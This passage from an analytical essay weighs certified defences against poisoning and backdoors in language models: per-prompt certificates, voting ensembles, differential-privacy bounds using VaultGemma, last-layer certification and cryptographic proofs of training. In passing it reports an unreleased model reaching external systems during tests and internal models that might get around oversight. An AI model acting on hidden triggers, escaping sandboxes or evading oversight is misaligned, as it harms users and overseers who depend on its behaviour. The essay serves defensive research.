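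The backdoor part of the certificate is also poorly suited to text. For images, we can describe the possible triggers as small changes to each pixel. A text trigger can be any phrase, so the set $V(x)$ of versions of a prompt would have to include the prompt with any phrase added anywhere. A bound over a set that large would almost certainly be useless.

### Is an unchanged prediction what we want?

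For a medical classifier, proving that poisoned data could not have changed a diagnosis is clearly worthwhile. The same guarantee is too strict for a general language model, which writes long answers, because an answer that says the same thing in other words counts as a failure. It is also too weak, because a model trained on clean data may also give harmful answers, and a certificate would only prove that the poison didn't cause them.

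The right property to guarantee also depends on how people use the model. For conversations with several turns, Ghitu and Wicker count an attack as unsuccessful if the attacker can't sustain the desired change from one turn to the next. That definition may suit an attack meant to make a model favour a company throughout a conversation, but it doesn't suit the agents of Hu and colleagues, where a single malicious command is enough for an attack to succeed.

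But I think the general dispute overlooks an advantage of certifying each prompt separately, which is that the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger. A service could try to certify each prompt as it arrives, and Ghitu and Wicker imagine an agent that attaches such a certificate to its answers so that users can decide whether to trust them. If most ordinary prompts could be certified, a prompt containing a planted trigger would stand out, because no sound method could certify it. This would address Dalrymple and colleagues' worry about backdoors that no amount of testing will find.

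Verified training would need very tight bounds to give guarantees for frontier models. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts fail certification and one prompt in a million contains a trigger. The service would then get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Today's methods would have failure rates far above 1%, since they can't certify anything about a large model trained from scratch.

### Voting among separately trained models

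Deep Partition Aggregation avoids the problem of bounding weights, but it would need many small models to tolerate 250 poisoned documents. Each inserted document can change one vote, so even if all the models would otherwise agree, the defender needs 501 of them to keep a majority. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the largest experiment among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models with 26 million parameters, which would be far worse than one model with 13 billion.

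The assumption that a single document can change a model's vote is very pessimistic, given that 100 documents failed to backdoor any model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If a defender could prove that each model withstands nine poisoned documents, 250 documents could change at most 25 votes. Then 51 unanimous models would be enough, each with about 255 million parameters. Mohgaonkar and colleagues already combine votes with bounds on each model in this way for image classifiers. For language models, the proof that each one withstands nine documents is still missing, and it would require bounding a transformer's training, though at a smaller scale.

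### Private training as a guarantee against poisoning

Differential privacy, unlike parameter bounds, already works for a language model trained from scratch. VaultGemma has a guarantee of $\epsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues present it as protection for personal data, but the group form of the privacy inequality also makes it a bound on poisoning. The table shows how far poisoned sequences could raise the chance of a behaviour that has a one-in-a-million chance under clean training, without violating the guarantee.

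| Poisoned sequences | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | no limit |

With 13 or more poisoned sequences, the $\delta$ term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits anything. These figures compare the poisoned run with one in which the same sequences are blank. If the comparison run has clean sequences in their place, each replacement takes two steps, which halves the budgets.

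The 250 poisoned documents in Souly et al. contain about 420,000 tokens, which fill at least 411 sequences. The factor in the inequality is then $e^{822}$, so VaultGemma's guarantee gives no protection against them. To guarantee that 411 poisoned sequences could not raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 50%, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.03, roughly 60 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

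The guarantee also applies to sequences after sampling and packing. Sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so a single document can use up much of the budget.

Analysing the whole group at once would give a better figure than chaining the inequality, though probably not a useful one. A clipped gradient could be up to 1.6 times as large as the standard deviation of the noise in its own direction. Each sequence entered about four batches on average, so 411 poisoned sequences would enter batches roughly 1,700 times in total, which is too many for the noise to mask, even though it can mask a single sequence.

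The attack might still fail, because clipping and noise could weaken it in practice. Repeating the experiment of Souly and colleagues on a privately trained model would be useful. Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no cases, but this is weak evidence about backdoors, because a model learns a backdoor from a pattern across many documents.

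Privacy at this level already reduces performance substantially. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues find it about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average factual-accuracy score on science topics is 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. An $\epsilon$ of 0.03 would reduce performance much more.

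### Certifying only the last stage

Certifying only a small layer on top of a frozen model leaves out pretraining, the stage that Souly et al. and Hu et al. attacked. Hu et al.'s backdoors survived later training on clean data, and a certificate for that training would not have revealed them.

A certified last stage still protects components that developers often retrain on data from outsiders, such as a classifier that reads a frozen language model's features and blocks harmful requests. If the developer updates the classifier with user reports, an attacker can send false ones. Existing methods for logistic last layers can limit the damage, but the guarantee covers only the classifier, not the language model.

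### Proofs of training

Cryptography can help answer a different question, whether a developer ran the training they claim. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset, the starting parameters and the settings without revealing them. A proof of training then lets an outsider verify that running the stated program on the committed data gives the final weights. With zero-knowledge proofs, the outsider learns nothing else about the data.

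In the notation used for the reachable set, such a proof establishes that $\theta=M(\mathcal D)$ for the committed dataset $\mathcal D$. It would detect an employee secretly replacing the weights or someone altering the data after the commitment, but not 250 poisoned web pages that were already in $\mathcal D$, because the developer would have trained on them as promised. It also establishes nothing about how the model behaves.

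Proofs of training would complement parameter bounds by confirming the data order, starting point and settings that the bounds assume. Without such proofs, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of these. The developer could also prove that the program computing the bounds ran correctly. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the system in a proof is the system in front of them, and Ammann lists the same problem among the open challenges of the ARIA programme. She expects zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware to help, but only after considerable further work. Proving every step of a large training run would also add a lot of computation to a method that already takes several times as much as ordinary training.

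### What laboratories offer as assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Laboratories' current assurances are mostly about procedures and containment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, drawing on management standards such as ISO 42001. It applies to OpenAI's publicly deployed models and to some internal models that might get around human oversight.

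According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened these safeguards. Such controls limit what a model can do during training, whatever the reason for its behaviour. They don't limit what it can learn from poisoned data, and they would not reveal a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears.
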